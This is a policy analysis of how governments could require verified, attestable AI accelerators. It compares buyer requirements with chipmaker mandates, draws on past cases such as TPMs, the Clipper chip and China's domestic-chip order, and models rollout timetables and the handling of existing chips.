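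A rival that complied before Nvidia would still have to manufacture its chips, and it depends on TSMC and the same three memory makers as everyone else. Nvidia is also ahead on some features, such as confidential computing, so a rival could not pressure Nvidia by complying first on those.

### One design for every customer

Designing an advanced chip costs so much that companies try to sell one design to as many customers as possible. Supporters of a buyer requirement are counting on this. If chipmakers put the required feature in their standard product, customers outside the rule get it too, so a law that covers, for example, 60 percent of sales would change all the chips.

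Whether this happens depends on the cost of making the feature. If the illustrative company left the security blocks out of the chips it sells to uncovered buyers, it would save 40 percent of $0.6 billion, or $240 million a year. That would hardly pay for maintaining a second design, so all buyers would get the blocks. Leaving out the guarantee processor would save $8 billion a year, so the company would almost certainly sell the processor as an optional add-on for covered operators.

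As a middle option, the company could put the circuits in every chip but switch them on only for customers who need them. The circuits would stay off for other buyers, but the regulator could change that later by extending the rule, without waiting for another redesign.

Cloud companies that design their own chips sell few or none of them, so they have few or no chip customers to lose. Under a buyer requirement, they could not install their own new chips without the feature, so they would have to add it or buy from Nvidia. They would very likely add it, especially since some already have parts of it. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company tracks the location of its TPUs across its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

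The buyer requirement is clearly better than a mandate on sales for chips that a company makes and keeps. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs Google keeps for itself make up nearly a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and a sales mandate would miss them. If Google then sold compliant TPUs to outside customers, it could also become the rival that puts pressure on Nvidia.

### When each lever is stronger

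The two levers can be compared with a single inequality. Let *x* be the fraction of the chipmaker's sales that a buyer requirement would actually destroy, after resales to other buyers, and *y* the same fraction for a mandate. Let *b* and *c* be the chances that each rule binds when the chips ship, meaning that it has survived and the government hasn't waived it. The buyer requirement is stronger when

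*x* × *b* > *y* × *c*.

A mandate on all sales has *y* = 1. At 60 percent coverage, *x* is 0.6 when chips are plentiful and 0.4 in a shortage, so the buyer requirement would have to be 1.7 to 2.5 times as likely to bind as the mandate, which seems unlikely. A government can enforce the mandate without stopping the country's AI projects, because it can fine a chipmaker while its chips continue to ship. Fining an operator for not buying a product that nobody sells would punish a company that can't fix the problem.

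A mandate that applies only to exports changes the comparison. Suppose 30 percent of the chipmaker's sales are exports. Then *y* is 0.3 when chips are plentiful, and a buyer requirement at 60 percent coverage is stronger unless it is less than half as likely to bind as the mandate. In a shortage, domestic buyers could take all the chips that would have been exported, and *y* would be zero. The chipmaker could then comply by leaving the foreign market, without redesigning anything.

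A government with no direct authority over the chipmaker might also prefer a buyer requirement. Britain, for example, could bind British operators wherever they build, while a condition on chips sold in Britain would apply only to those sales. But either rule would cover only a small share of the market, and Nvidia would probably ignore it unless the feature cost almost nothing or other countries joined in.

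### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing the United States has to a supply-side mandate. The bill that eight House members introduced in May 2025 would have required chipmakers to build location verification into chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A House committee passed a weaker version in March 2026. Rehman quotes its main provisions and compares them with the original.

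Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or periodic site inspections, so it could meet the requirement through inspections alone, without any change to the chips.

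The duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. A standard tied to existing technology can spread features that chipmakers already have, but it gives them no reason to invent new ones and a reason to call new ones infeasible.

The second stage could affect chip design. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then require them within a further two years. If the act became law in December 2026, the deadlines would be December 2027 for the basic duty, December 2028 for the assessment and December 2030 for any stronger mechanisms. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days for the basic duty and one year for the assessment. It also said the department "shall" require the stronger mechanisms, where the newer text says "may".

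That one word greatly affects a chipmaker's planning. If the law has a 5 percent chance of repeal each year and the department has an even chance of using its power, a company designing a chip in 2026 would face about a 41 percent chance that the requirement exists in 2030. The act covers only exported chips, so a requirement on domestic buyers could put more sales at risk than this mandate.

The bill has nonetheless come close to passing. In July, Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported on the move to add three China-focused export measures to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, as Faisal explains, and Congress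 has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was not public as of 5 December, so the deadlines above could still change.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law requires it, but nobody can prove this without deploying it at that scale.

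Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who cosponsors the act, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that whenever technical safeguards came up in private discussions, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview, which appeared on 12 November.

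This account is one politician's memory of private conversations, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports it. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts it interviewed agreed. Working prototypes of location verification exist for the H100. The industry association could still be right that nobody has shown that the technology works reliably across millions of chips, but that is a reason for a trial and a gradual start, which the act's one-year deadline allows.

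Nvidia then took its strongest public steps yet against chip smuggling. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate, it announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. Nvidia also asked Congress to put the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access into law, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Huang had previously said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's chips, but at the hearing he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

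Nvidia imposed its own requirement on buyers while Congress was considering a mandate and investigating the company. The timing suggests that this pressure worked before any mandate became law, although the remote-access rules had also just taken effect for Nvidia's customers. But Nvidia gave up very little, because the software already existed and requiring it meant no change to any chip.

Even the commitment to use Nvidia's location check is vague. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of covered chips or a penalty for operators who decline. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that this kind of check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to distinguish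 neighboring data centers.

The same announcement contains some evidence about voluntary demand. At the time, Fleet Intelligence monitored just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted across all makers. Attestation was free, but few operators had adopted it. That fits the view that customers won't demand protection against themselves unless a law or a supplier makes them.

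Congressman Foster intends to go beyond location with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That would combine the two levers, because the operator would need a licence and the chip would need a way to prove the operator had one.

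### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's main public argument against built-in controls is about security and trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the alleged risk of back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a reduced-performance accelerator made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

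A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that any built-in means of remote access or shutdown is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually find, and that it would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption device in 1993, with a spare key for investigators, and a researcher soon found a way to defeat the government's access. Reber also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can locate or erase remotely, because the owner controls those features.

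Much of this argument doesn't apply to attestation. A chip that signs a statement about its firmware or responds to a timed location request gives the outsider information but no control over the chip. A thief who extracted the chip's key could forge its responses but could not shut the chip down or read its data. Customers already trust Nvidia with more power than this, since the company signs the firmware that runs on all its GPUs.

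A mechanism can be a back door even if it is published. The US government announced the Clipper chip openly, and it was still a bad idea. Reber's objection depends on whether the mechanism lets someone other than the owner control the device, so it is strong against remote shutdown and against proposals like the one Foster described to Reuters in 2025, in which an unlicensed chip would not start. A stolen licensing key or a failed licensing server could stop many data centers at once. A drafter can avoid most of this danger by limiting the rule to signed reports that the operator can inspect before sending.

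Reber's other distinction, between tools that customers choose and controls imposed on them, has become harder for Nvidia to maintain. Foreign neoclouds no longer have a free choice about using Fleet Intelligence, although it is still software that the operator installs and it can't disable a chip.

The H20 episode is a reason to lower the model's cost of distrust, which favors the feature. Leaving verification out of the H20 did not protect Nvidia from suspicion, even though nobody has publicly shown that the chip contained a back door and Congress had not passed any law requiring one. China may have raised the issue partly because it wants its companies to buy domestic accelerators. If Chinese buyers are going to leave anyway, those lost sales should not count as a cost of complying, and the security blocks would cost $1.6 billion instead of $7.2 billion. Even a fragile rule covering 10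 percent of sales, with $4.8 billion at risk, would then be enough when chips are plentiful.

Less is known about buyers elsewhere. Richard Rudometkin, the global sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules could slow business with honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region". But he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get their GPUs approved. This is one reseller's opinion during a shortage, but it suggests that some foreign buyers worry more about losing access to chips than about proving where the chips are.

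## Checking the prediction against past buyer requirements

If the incentive model is right, buyers with a small share of a market can get cheap features but not expensive ones, and a seller with plenty of other customers can ignore these buyers. No government has tested this on AI accelerators, but buyers have tried to change other products, and some of those attempts left enough evidence to compare with the prediction.

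In some cases the buyers wanted the feature for themselves, as a company wants encrypted disks in case an employee loses a laptop. Sellers can charge extra for such a feature. In other cases the feature served someone else, such as the police or a government with an industrial policy, and the buyers would have preferred to do without it. Sellers supply that kind of feature only because of the pressure behind the requirement.

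The comparison covers only six cases, and they are well known because something memorable happened in each. A purchasing rule that suppliers ignored would leave little record, so the list probably makes buyers look more powerful than they are. None of the cases involved a vendor as dominant as Nvidia selling during a shortage.

| Case | Buyers' share | What sellers did | How long it took | Whether buyers used the feature |
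|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security chips (TPMs) in PCs: US Defense Department rule, 2007 | Under 1% of PC sales | Kept selling what they already had | No time; TPM laptops were on sale by March 2006 | Often for disk encryption, rarely for remote checks |
| The same chips: Windows 11, 2021 | About three quarters of PCs ran Windows | Put a TPM in almost every new PC | Five years from Microsoft's first rule for new PCs | As above |
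| Caliptra, an open root of trust, 2022 | Large, but no exact figure | Helped to write the design | About two years to a first full version | No public count |
| Confidential computing under an EU finance law, 2025 | Unknown | Already sold it | No time | 37% of surveyed financial firms in production |
| Clipper encryption phone, 1993 | 90% of the first planned batch | One company changed its product | Months | Hardly at all |
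| Domestic chips in China's state-funded data centers, 2025 | Unknown | Huawei raised shipments; Nvidia sold elsewhere | Under a year, with other causes | Probably, since chips were scarce |
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment, 2007 | Donor-backed purchases for 73 countries | Two companies expanded supply; a third joined later | Three years to the first supply deals | Nearly half the target children by 2018 |

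### Security chips in PCs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component that stores a computer's keys and records fingerprints of the software the computer starts. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required every new computer the department bought, from servers to handheld organisers, to include a TPM "where such technology is available". Offices that bought a computer without one had to justify it in writing.

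The department was a small customer for the PC industry. It had about seven million computing devices at the end of that decade. If it replaced a quarter of them each year, it bought about 1.75 million, or 0.65 percent of the roughly 270 million PCs sold worldwide in 2007. The model predicts that a buyer this small will get a feature only if it costs the seller almost nothing.

In this case the sellers didn't need to do anything. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reports that the Army bought Dell and Gateway laptops with the right version of the TPM in March 2006, 16 months before the department-wide rule. Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security*, a page from the trade body behind the TPM, says that more than 100 million computers shipped with one and that some large companies also asked for it in their tenders. The rule probably reassured PC makers that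 the chip was worth keeping, but they had started fitting it for business customers in general.

Microsoft had far more power over PC makers. From July 2016 it required the newer TPM 2.0 in most new Windows 10 computers, and in 2021 it made TPM 2.0 a condition for running Windows 11. But Microsoft sold the operating system that PC makers needed rather than buying their computers, so its condition worked more like a mandate on manufacturers than like a buyer requirement. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) gives operating-system vendors part of the credit for the spread of TPMs, along with the Defense Department's rules. Many existing machines could also meet Windows 11's TPM requirement without added hardware, because their processors already contained a TPM that the owner only had to switch on.

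By 2024 TPMs were common on most corporate networks, and owners widely used them for disk encryption, which protects their own data. Remote attestation was much less developed. The NSA found that few vendors published the reference fingerprints needed to interpret a TPM's measurements, and that no finished product combined those measurements with network access decisions. By then the Defense Department had been buying the chips for 17 years. Its current instruction, issued in 2014, requires offices to buy devices with TPMs but not to use the chips, although separate security guides call for using them to protect passwords and disks.

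Reluctance to be monitored can't fully explain why attestation lagged, because the organisation checking the computers usually owned them. The supporting products and data were also missing. Accelerators are in a better position, since Nvidia publishes reference values for its GPUs. Even so, if a rule covers only the purchase, a data center could fill up with compliant chips that are never used to verify anything.

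Some outsiders have made people use the TPMs in their PCs. Since 2021, Riot Games has required TPM 2.0 to play its shooter Valorant on Windows 11, because the chip makes it harder for banned cheaters to return. Players gain little from proving facts about their own PCs, but they have to do it to play. A licence to run a large cluster would work the same way.

Some cloud systems imitate a TPM in software. The NSA says these do not satisfy the department's instruction unless they draw on a physical TPM. A drafter should expect similar substitutes for an accelerator's root of trust and exclude them in the definition.

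### A root of trust that buyers helped to design

Caliptra involves the same companies that a verified-hardware rule would involve. In October 2022, Google and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers of data center chips, joined AMD and Nvidia in publishing a specification for a root of trust that any chip designer could build into a processor or accelerator. The design is open for anyone to inspect, and its first full version came out in 2024.

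A cloud company that runs chips from several makers has to check each maker's firmware differently, and it often can't see how the underlying security works. A shared, open design makes the checks more uniform and easier to audit, which gave the buyers a practical reason to want one. The chipmakers had good reason to cooperate with such large customers, but no buyer is known to have threatened to stop purchases.

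The design took about two years, and chipmakers then had to fit it into their own development schedules. There is no public count of the accelerators that contain it. In 2025, three years after the announcement, vendors still attested in different ways. Even though large customers and chipmakers both wanted the feature, it did not quickly lead to a common standard. The estimate of 18 months to four years for new security features therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps a little optimistic.

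Caliptra can verify that a chip started with approved firmware, but it does not record how much computation a training run used. Regulators would care more about that information than cloud companies would. Caliptra's history is therefore good evidence that large buyers can get chipmakers to include a root of trust, but weak evidence that they could get hardware that measures computation.

### Confidential computing in regulated firms

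The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the closest of these cases in legal form, because it places a duty on technology buyers, not hardware makers. Financial firms have had to protect their data "at rest, in use or in transit" since January 2025. The act doesn't require confidential computing, as Ubuntu's *Confidential computing and the new regulatory focus on data in use* points out, but the technology is an obvious way to protect data in use.

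Sellers already had confidential computing on the market, so DORA could at most increase its sales. The industry group that promotes it, the Confidential Computing Consortium, dates from 2019, a year before the European Commission proposed the law, and Nvidia announced the feature for its H100 in 2022.

The main evidence that it did so is a July 2025 survey of 600 IT managers by the market research firm IDC. The consortium paid for the resulting report, *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), which says that DORA made 77 percent of respondents more likely to consider confidential computing. But 52 percent said "a little more likely" and only 25 percent "much more likely", and considering a product does not mean buying it.

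Most respondents also worked outside the law's direct scope. Only 100 of the 600 were in financial services, and 165 were in France or Germany, the two EU countries in the survey. If financial services had the same share of respondents in every country, about 28 respondents came from EU financial firms. The other answers may reflect a general belief that regulation favors the technology.

The figures for actual use are more mixed. In the survey, 18 percent of all organisations and 37 percent of those in financial services ran confidential computing in production. That fits the idea that regulated buyers adopt it first, although banks also have more to lose from a leak. France and Germany together had only 14 percent in production, compared with 20 percent in the other countries, yet they had the two highest rates of pilot projects, 74 and 65 percent. DORA had applied for only six months,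 so it may have prompted pilot projects that had not yet reached production. A later survey of EU banks would be much better evidence of this than the 77 percent figure.

Forough and colleagues cite the same survey to say that 75 percent of organisations are adopting the technology, a figure that includes the 57 percent still running pilots. In their own review, they find some of the hardware mature enough for targeted use, but no established framework that protects a system of AI agents from end to end.

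In the survey, 84.5 percent of respondents named the difficulty of validating attestation as an obstacle, more than named any other. Nearly two thirds cited a lack of standards, and only 21 percent cited slower computing. As with TPMs, firms found it easier to obtain the hardware than to check what it reported. A regulator could remove some of the checking work by publishing an approved verifier and a common report format before the requirement takes effect.

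### The Clipper phone

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls from an ordinary telephone. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and it persuaded AT&T to replace the encryption with the Clipper chip, for which the government would hold spare keys. FBI director William Sessions (1993) briefed the White House on the plan to buy 9,000 of the devices at about $1,000 each. AT&T was due to have made 10,000 by April 1993.

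The government was therefore ready to buy 90 percent of the first batch. AT&T agreed and changed the product within months, but it was probably responding more to the market the government might create than to the order itself. The $9 million was trivial for a company of AT&T's size, and according to BRG's *Nervous System*, AT&T had asked for key escrow (the system of spare keys) to become a national standard, with AT&T as the market leader.

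That market never appeared. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* by Matt Blaze, who found the chip's flaw while working at AT&T. No other company built a commercial product around the chip.

Blaze blames the device's poor sales on both the spare keys and the high price. Sessions expected the device to cost the government about the same with ordinary encryption, so the chip did not cause the high price. But AT&T recalled the version with ordinary encryption before anyone could see how well it would sell. Buyers who distrusted the chip could also use strong encryption programs such as Nautilus and PGPfone, which Crypto Museum says their developers released to the public in response to Clipper.

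In the incentive model's terms, AT&T lost almost all its private sales to distrust. Buyers should distrust signed reports much less than they distrusted spare keys, and an operator who refuses an Nvidia accelerator can't download a free substitute.

The unopened boxes show a separate risk of purchase commitments. The government received the hardware it paid for, but its own agencies had little use for it. Payment for verified accelerators should therefore depend on the chips entering service and submitting valid reports.

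### Domestic chips in Chinese data centers

In late 2025 Chinese authorities told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, citing Reuters, says that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed, and that officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The authorities had earlier asked data center operators to buy at least half their chips from domestic makers.

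The share of demand the order covered is unknown. State-funded projects had drawn $100 billion since 2021, but Reuters' sources could not say whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Many buyers presumably would have preferred Nvidia's chips, since smugglers were still selling them. The requirement served the government's aim of not depending on American suppliers, so it belongs with the features imposed on buyers for someone else's benefit.

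Sales then moved in the direction Beijing wanted. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers in the count grew. These were the latest figures available in early December.

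We can't tell how much of this the instruction caused. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists American export limits alongside Beijing's promotion of local chips and its approval process for imports. The decline also began before the instruction. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95 percent of the market before the export controls. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share had fallen to about 40 percent in 2025, roughly level with Huawei.

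The best evidence that Beijing's demand mattered is that Nvidia's sales in China stalled even after Washington relaxed its controls. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, but by then Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips. If American restrictions had been the only obstacle, Nvidia's sales should have recovered quickly, because AI chips were still in short supply in China.

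The size of the loss is uncertain too. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to drop to about 8 percent in 2026, far below IDC's 34 percent for the first half. The two firms may be measuring different things. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Some of the work that is hardest to move to other chips may therefore still run on Nvidia's.

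Nvidia could not respond by adding a feature, because a redesigned chip would still come from a non-Chinese company, so it sold its chips to other customers. Its worldwide revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier, and its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no sales of data center computing chips in China, according to Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*. This matches the model's prediction that when the covered share is small and chips are scarce, the seller loses the regulated buyers with little effect on its total sales.

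Huawei's response supports another part of the model. China did not need Nvidia to comply, because Huawei could supply a chip that met the requirement and had a strong incentive to make more. A country that required verified hardware would be in a similar position only if AMD, Google or another company already sold a compliant accelerator in large numbers. China also had strong control over the buyers because the state was paying for the data centers. To get comparable influence over private companies, a regulator would need to make a licence or a tax break conditional on compliance.

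### A guaranteed market for vaccines

None of the requirements above guaranteed a long-term market. The clearest example of such a guarantee is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. Aarne, Fist and Withers modeled their proposed "advance export market commitments" for chips on it. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, three economists who helped design the commitment, describe how it worked in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

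The scheme was based on a projected need for 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that committed to supply *X* million doses a year secured *X*/200 of the fund, which it received as a top-up on its first sales. In return, it accepted a price cap of $3.50 a dose for ten years. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Both later increased their commitments, and the Serum Institute, an Indian manufacturer, qualified in 2019.

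By 2016 the vaccine was available in 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and annual supply had passed 160 million doses. Nearly half the target children in those countries were receiving it by 2018, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved 700,000 lives.

That estimate is for the vaccine, though, and the commitment may account for only part of it. A version for rich countries already existed in 2007, and versions suited to poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, so nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the scheme.

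They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international organisation bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. The comparison is reasonable, but it uses only one other vaccine, and differences between the manufacturers or the diseases could explain some of the gap.

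They also argue that the vaccine was so cheap for the good it did that even a small chance of speeding it up justified the commitment. That argument doesn't apply to chips, because nobody has measured the benefit of verified hardware.

Activists also objected that the $3.50 price was more than the vaccine cost to make. Both companies kept supplying it after the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have taken part for less than $3.50. But they calculate, under one set of assumptions, that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was at least a 4 percent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price.

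A government making a similar offer to chipmakers would know just as little about their costs. In the model, the security blocks cost the chipmaker $1.6 billion in the first year if buyers don't distrust them, so a fund the size of the vaccine commitment would cover almost all of that. The same fund would cover only about 7 percent of the $21 billion for a guarantee processor. The vaccine case is also weak evidence for the processor, because the donors mostly had to get companies to expand production of a nearly finished product, not invent one.

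The payment would need a different design if Nvidia were the main recipient. Kremer and colleagues show that a simple subsidy on each dose lets a monopolist collect the entire fund without building more capacity, so they favor tying the money to a promise of supply. In a chip shortage, a bonus on each verified GPU could pay Nvidia for units it would have sold anyway. The government could instead pay only for verified chips beyond an agreed baseline, or reserve part of the money for a second supplier. Companies would lobby over the specification in either case, as Kremer and colleagues expect when a product is close to market.

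### Which kind of feature verified hardware is

The incentive model leaves out what buyers might pay for a feature. If *B* is the extra yearly profit a chipmaker earns from customers who want it, the company should add the feature when

*B* + *s* × *k* × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *r*) × *M* > *F* + *U* + *D*.

For business PCs with TPMs, *B* was probably enough by itself, so a tiny covered share did no harm. For Clipper, *B* was close to zero and *D* was large.

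The amount needed per accelerator is not always high. At $50,000 per GPU, the illustrative chipmaker sells eight million a year. To cover the security blocks, customers would have to pay about $200 per GPU in the first year, when the total is $1.6 billion, and $75 after that. A company with a secret model worth billions of dollars might gladly pay $200 per GPU to protect it from theft, but it would have much less reason to pay for a meter that a regulator uses to check how large its training run was.

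Most of what a regulator wants from verified hardware is of this second type. Operators gain little from proving where their chips are, how much computing they have done or which chips worked together. TPMs and confidential computing spread because they protected the buyer's own data, so their success is weak evidence that buyers will demand a meter. Clipper and the Chinese data centers are closer comparisons, and they ended very differently. China controlled the funding and had a domestic supplier, whereas American telephone users could decline to buy.

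The important exception is the security of model weights. AI developers want to protect their weights from spies, rogue employees and the cloud companies they rent from, and attestation, confidential computing and tamper protection all help. A regulator can use the same features. For example, a seal that shows a developer that someone has opened a server can also show an inspector that the operator has interfered with a chip. Rules that begin with these features would have some support from the companies they regulate, as Petrie and colleagues assume in their plan to let customer demand come first.

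What developers want overlaps only partly with what a regulator needs. A developer protecting its weights wants to choose the software that its chips accept and to receive the chips' reports itself, so a regulator would have to insist on receiving them too. If a developer worries only about outsiders, it may be satisfied with locks, guards and trusted technicians, which don't stop the developer from tampering with its own chips. The regulator would therefore still have to require protection against the owner and make a licence or some other benefit depend on it, even if customers had already paid for most of the hardware.

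## Setting the timetable and dealing with existing chips

A regulator that requires such protection must set a date after which covered operators may install only accelerators that have it. Operators will have no compliant chips to buy if the date is too early, and will already have filled their data centers with unprotected chips if it is too late.

### From a published standard to a working cluster

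A standards body must publish the specification before chipmakers can design to it. TSMC must then produce the chips, and operators must install them, before a regulator has anything to enforce.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the security features, and it expected tamper protection to be the hardest part. Ansari cites the same paper for a further four years until enough of the chips are in use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne arrive at 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years (a figure from Epoch AI) for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier AI. They call their design figure rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. The agreement between the two totals is weak evidence, because Aarne also co-wrote the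 CNAS paper.

Neither total includes the time needed to write the standard. The companies behind Caliptra, the open root of trust, took about two years to reach a first full version. If an agency started writing in January 2027 and took as long, CNAS's design times imply that the chips would go on sale between mid-2030 and early 2033. Epoch's replacement times imply that they would displace older chips at the frontier between early 2033 and late 2036. Chipmakers could save some of that time by starting design work from a draft of the standard.

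No one appears to have published a shorter estimate since. Ansari's survey of April 2026 repeats the 2024 figures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, says verifying compliance with data center rules looks possible "within a few years", but only if governments make a serious effort to build and install the hardware. Petrie and Aarne wanted their guarantee processor ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest wave of construction. Their estimate counts from the day a chipmaker starts work, and no chipmaker has said it has started, so a built-in version will not be ready by 2027.

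Progress on prototypes is uneven. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs. By October 2026, customers could rent protected racks of 72 GPUs. That was fast, but Nvidia had already planned the feature for its customers and must have started designing it earlier. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering, which customers have little reason to request. The lower end of the estimates therefore seems plausible for features that chipmakers want to sell, and the upper end for features that only a regulator wants.

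### How quickly old chips lose their importance

Suppose that total computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year, that every chip sold after the start date complies, and that nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years, old chips make up a share

1 ÷ *g*^*t*

of all capacity.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the share falls to 10% |
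|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% | 2.5 years |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 5.7 years |
| 1.2-fold | 83% | 69% | 58% | 12.6 years |

The top row fits Epoch's replacement times reasonably well, since if total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, old chips would make up 8 percent of it after 2.7 years and 3 percent after 3.9.

The growth rate matters more than anything the regulator controls. At 2.5-fold growth, later purchases soon far exceed earlier ones, so Ammann and Dalrymple are wrong to warn that the data centers of the next few years will contain most of the AI hardware of the future. They would be right if growth slowed sharply, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that the trend can continue past 2030, when AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity production.

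Even when growth is fast, if the start date is delayed by two years, old chips would make up 40 percent of capacity three years after the original date, instead of 6 percent. The stock of old chips would also be 6.25 times as large, because operators would keep adding to it during the delay.

The assumption most likely to fail is that every new chip complies. Chipmakers would probably put a cheap feature in all their chips but sell an expensive one only to covered operators. If 60 percent of new capacity complied, unverified chips would still hold 64 percent of the total after one year, 50 percent after two and 44 percent after three, and their share would never fall below 40 percent. The table would then apply only to the covered operators' own fleets. Retiring old chips early would lower the unverified share. If every new chip complied and owners scrapped a fifth of the old ones each year,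 that share would be about 3 percent after three years instead of 6.

Inspectors have to count chips, and a small share of capacity can still be a lot of chips. If new accelerators are 2.5 times as fast as old ones, old chips that provide 6 percent of capacity are about 15 percent of all chips. Old chips also keep their speed. The world's capacity at the end of 2025, about 15 million H100-equivalents, was enough to do roughly 100 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once in 100 days. So the table should reassure a regulator who worries about the newest and largest models, but not one who thinks a model of Grok 4's size is already dangerous in the wrong hands.

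### Exempting, registering or moving old chips

Exempting existing chips outright is the simplest choice, and operators would resist it least. But it leaves the regulator without a list of the exempt chips, so an operator could install unverified chips after the start date and claim to have owned them all along, or buy exempt chips second-hand from a company that is upgrading.

Registration mostly solves the problem of existing chips. The operator reports each old chip's serial number and location, and the record follows the chip when someone sells it. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set up such a registry in less than a year. They caution that ordinary serial numbers are easy to fake, so chips that can sign a statement of identity should do so. Nvidia's Hopper chips can do this through the company's confidential computing tools. For older models, the registry would depend on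 purchase records and inspections.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving scattered chips into a few monitored data centers, where their owners would still own them and use them remotely. This makes little sense for a covered operator's main sites, since bringing cameras to 100,000 GPUs is much easier than moving the GPUs. It might suit small lots, such as chips that a cloud company is about to sell. But 20,000 H100s need about 30 megawatts, and the operator of a site with that much spare power would earn more by using it for newer chips that do more computing per watt.

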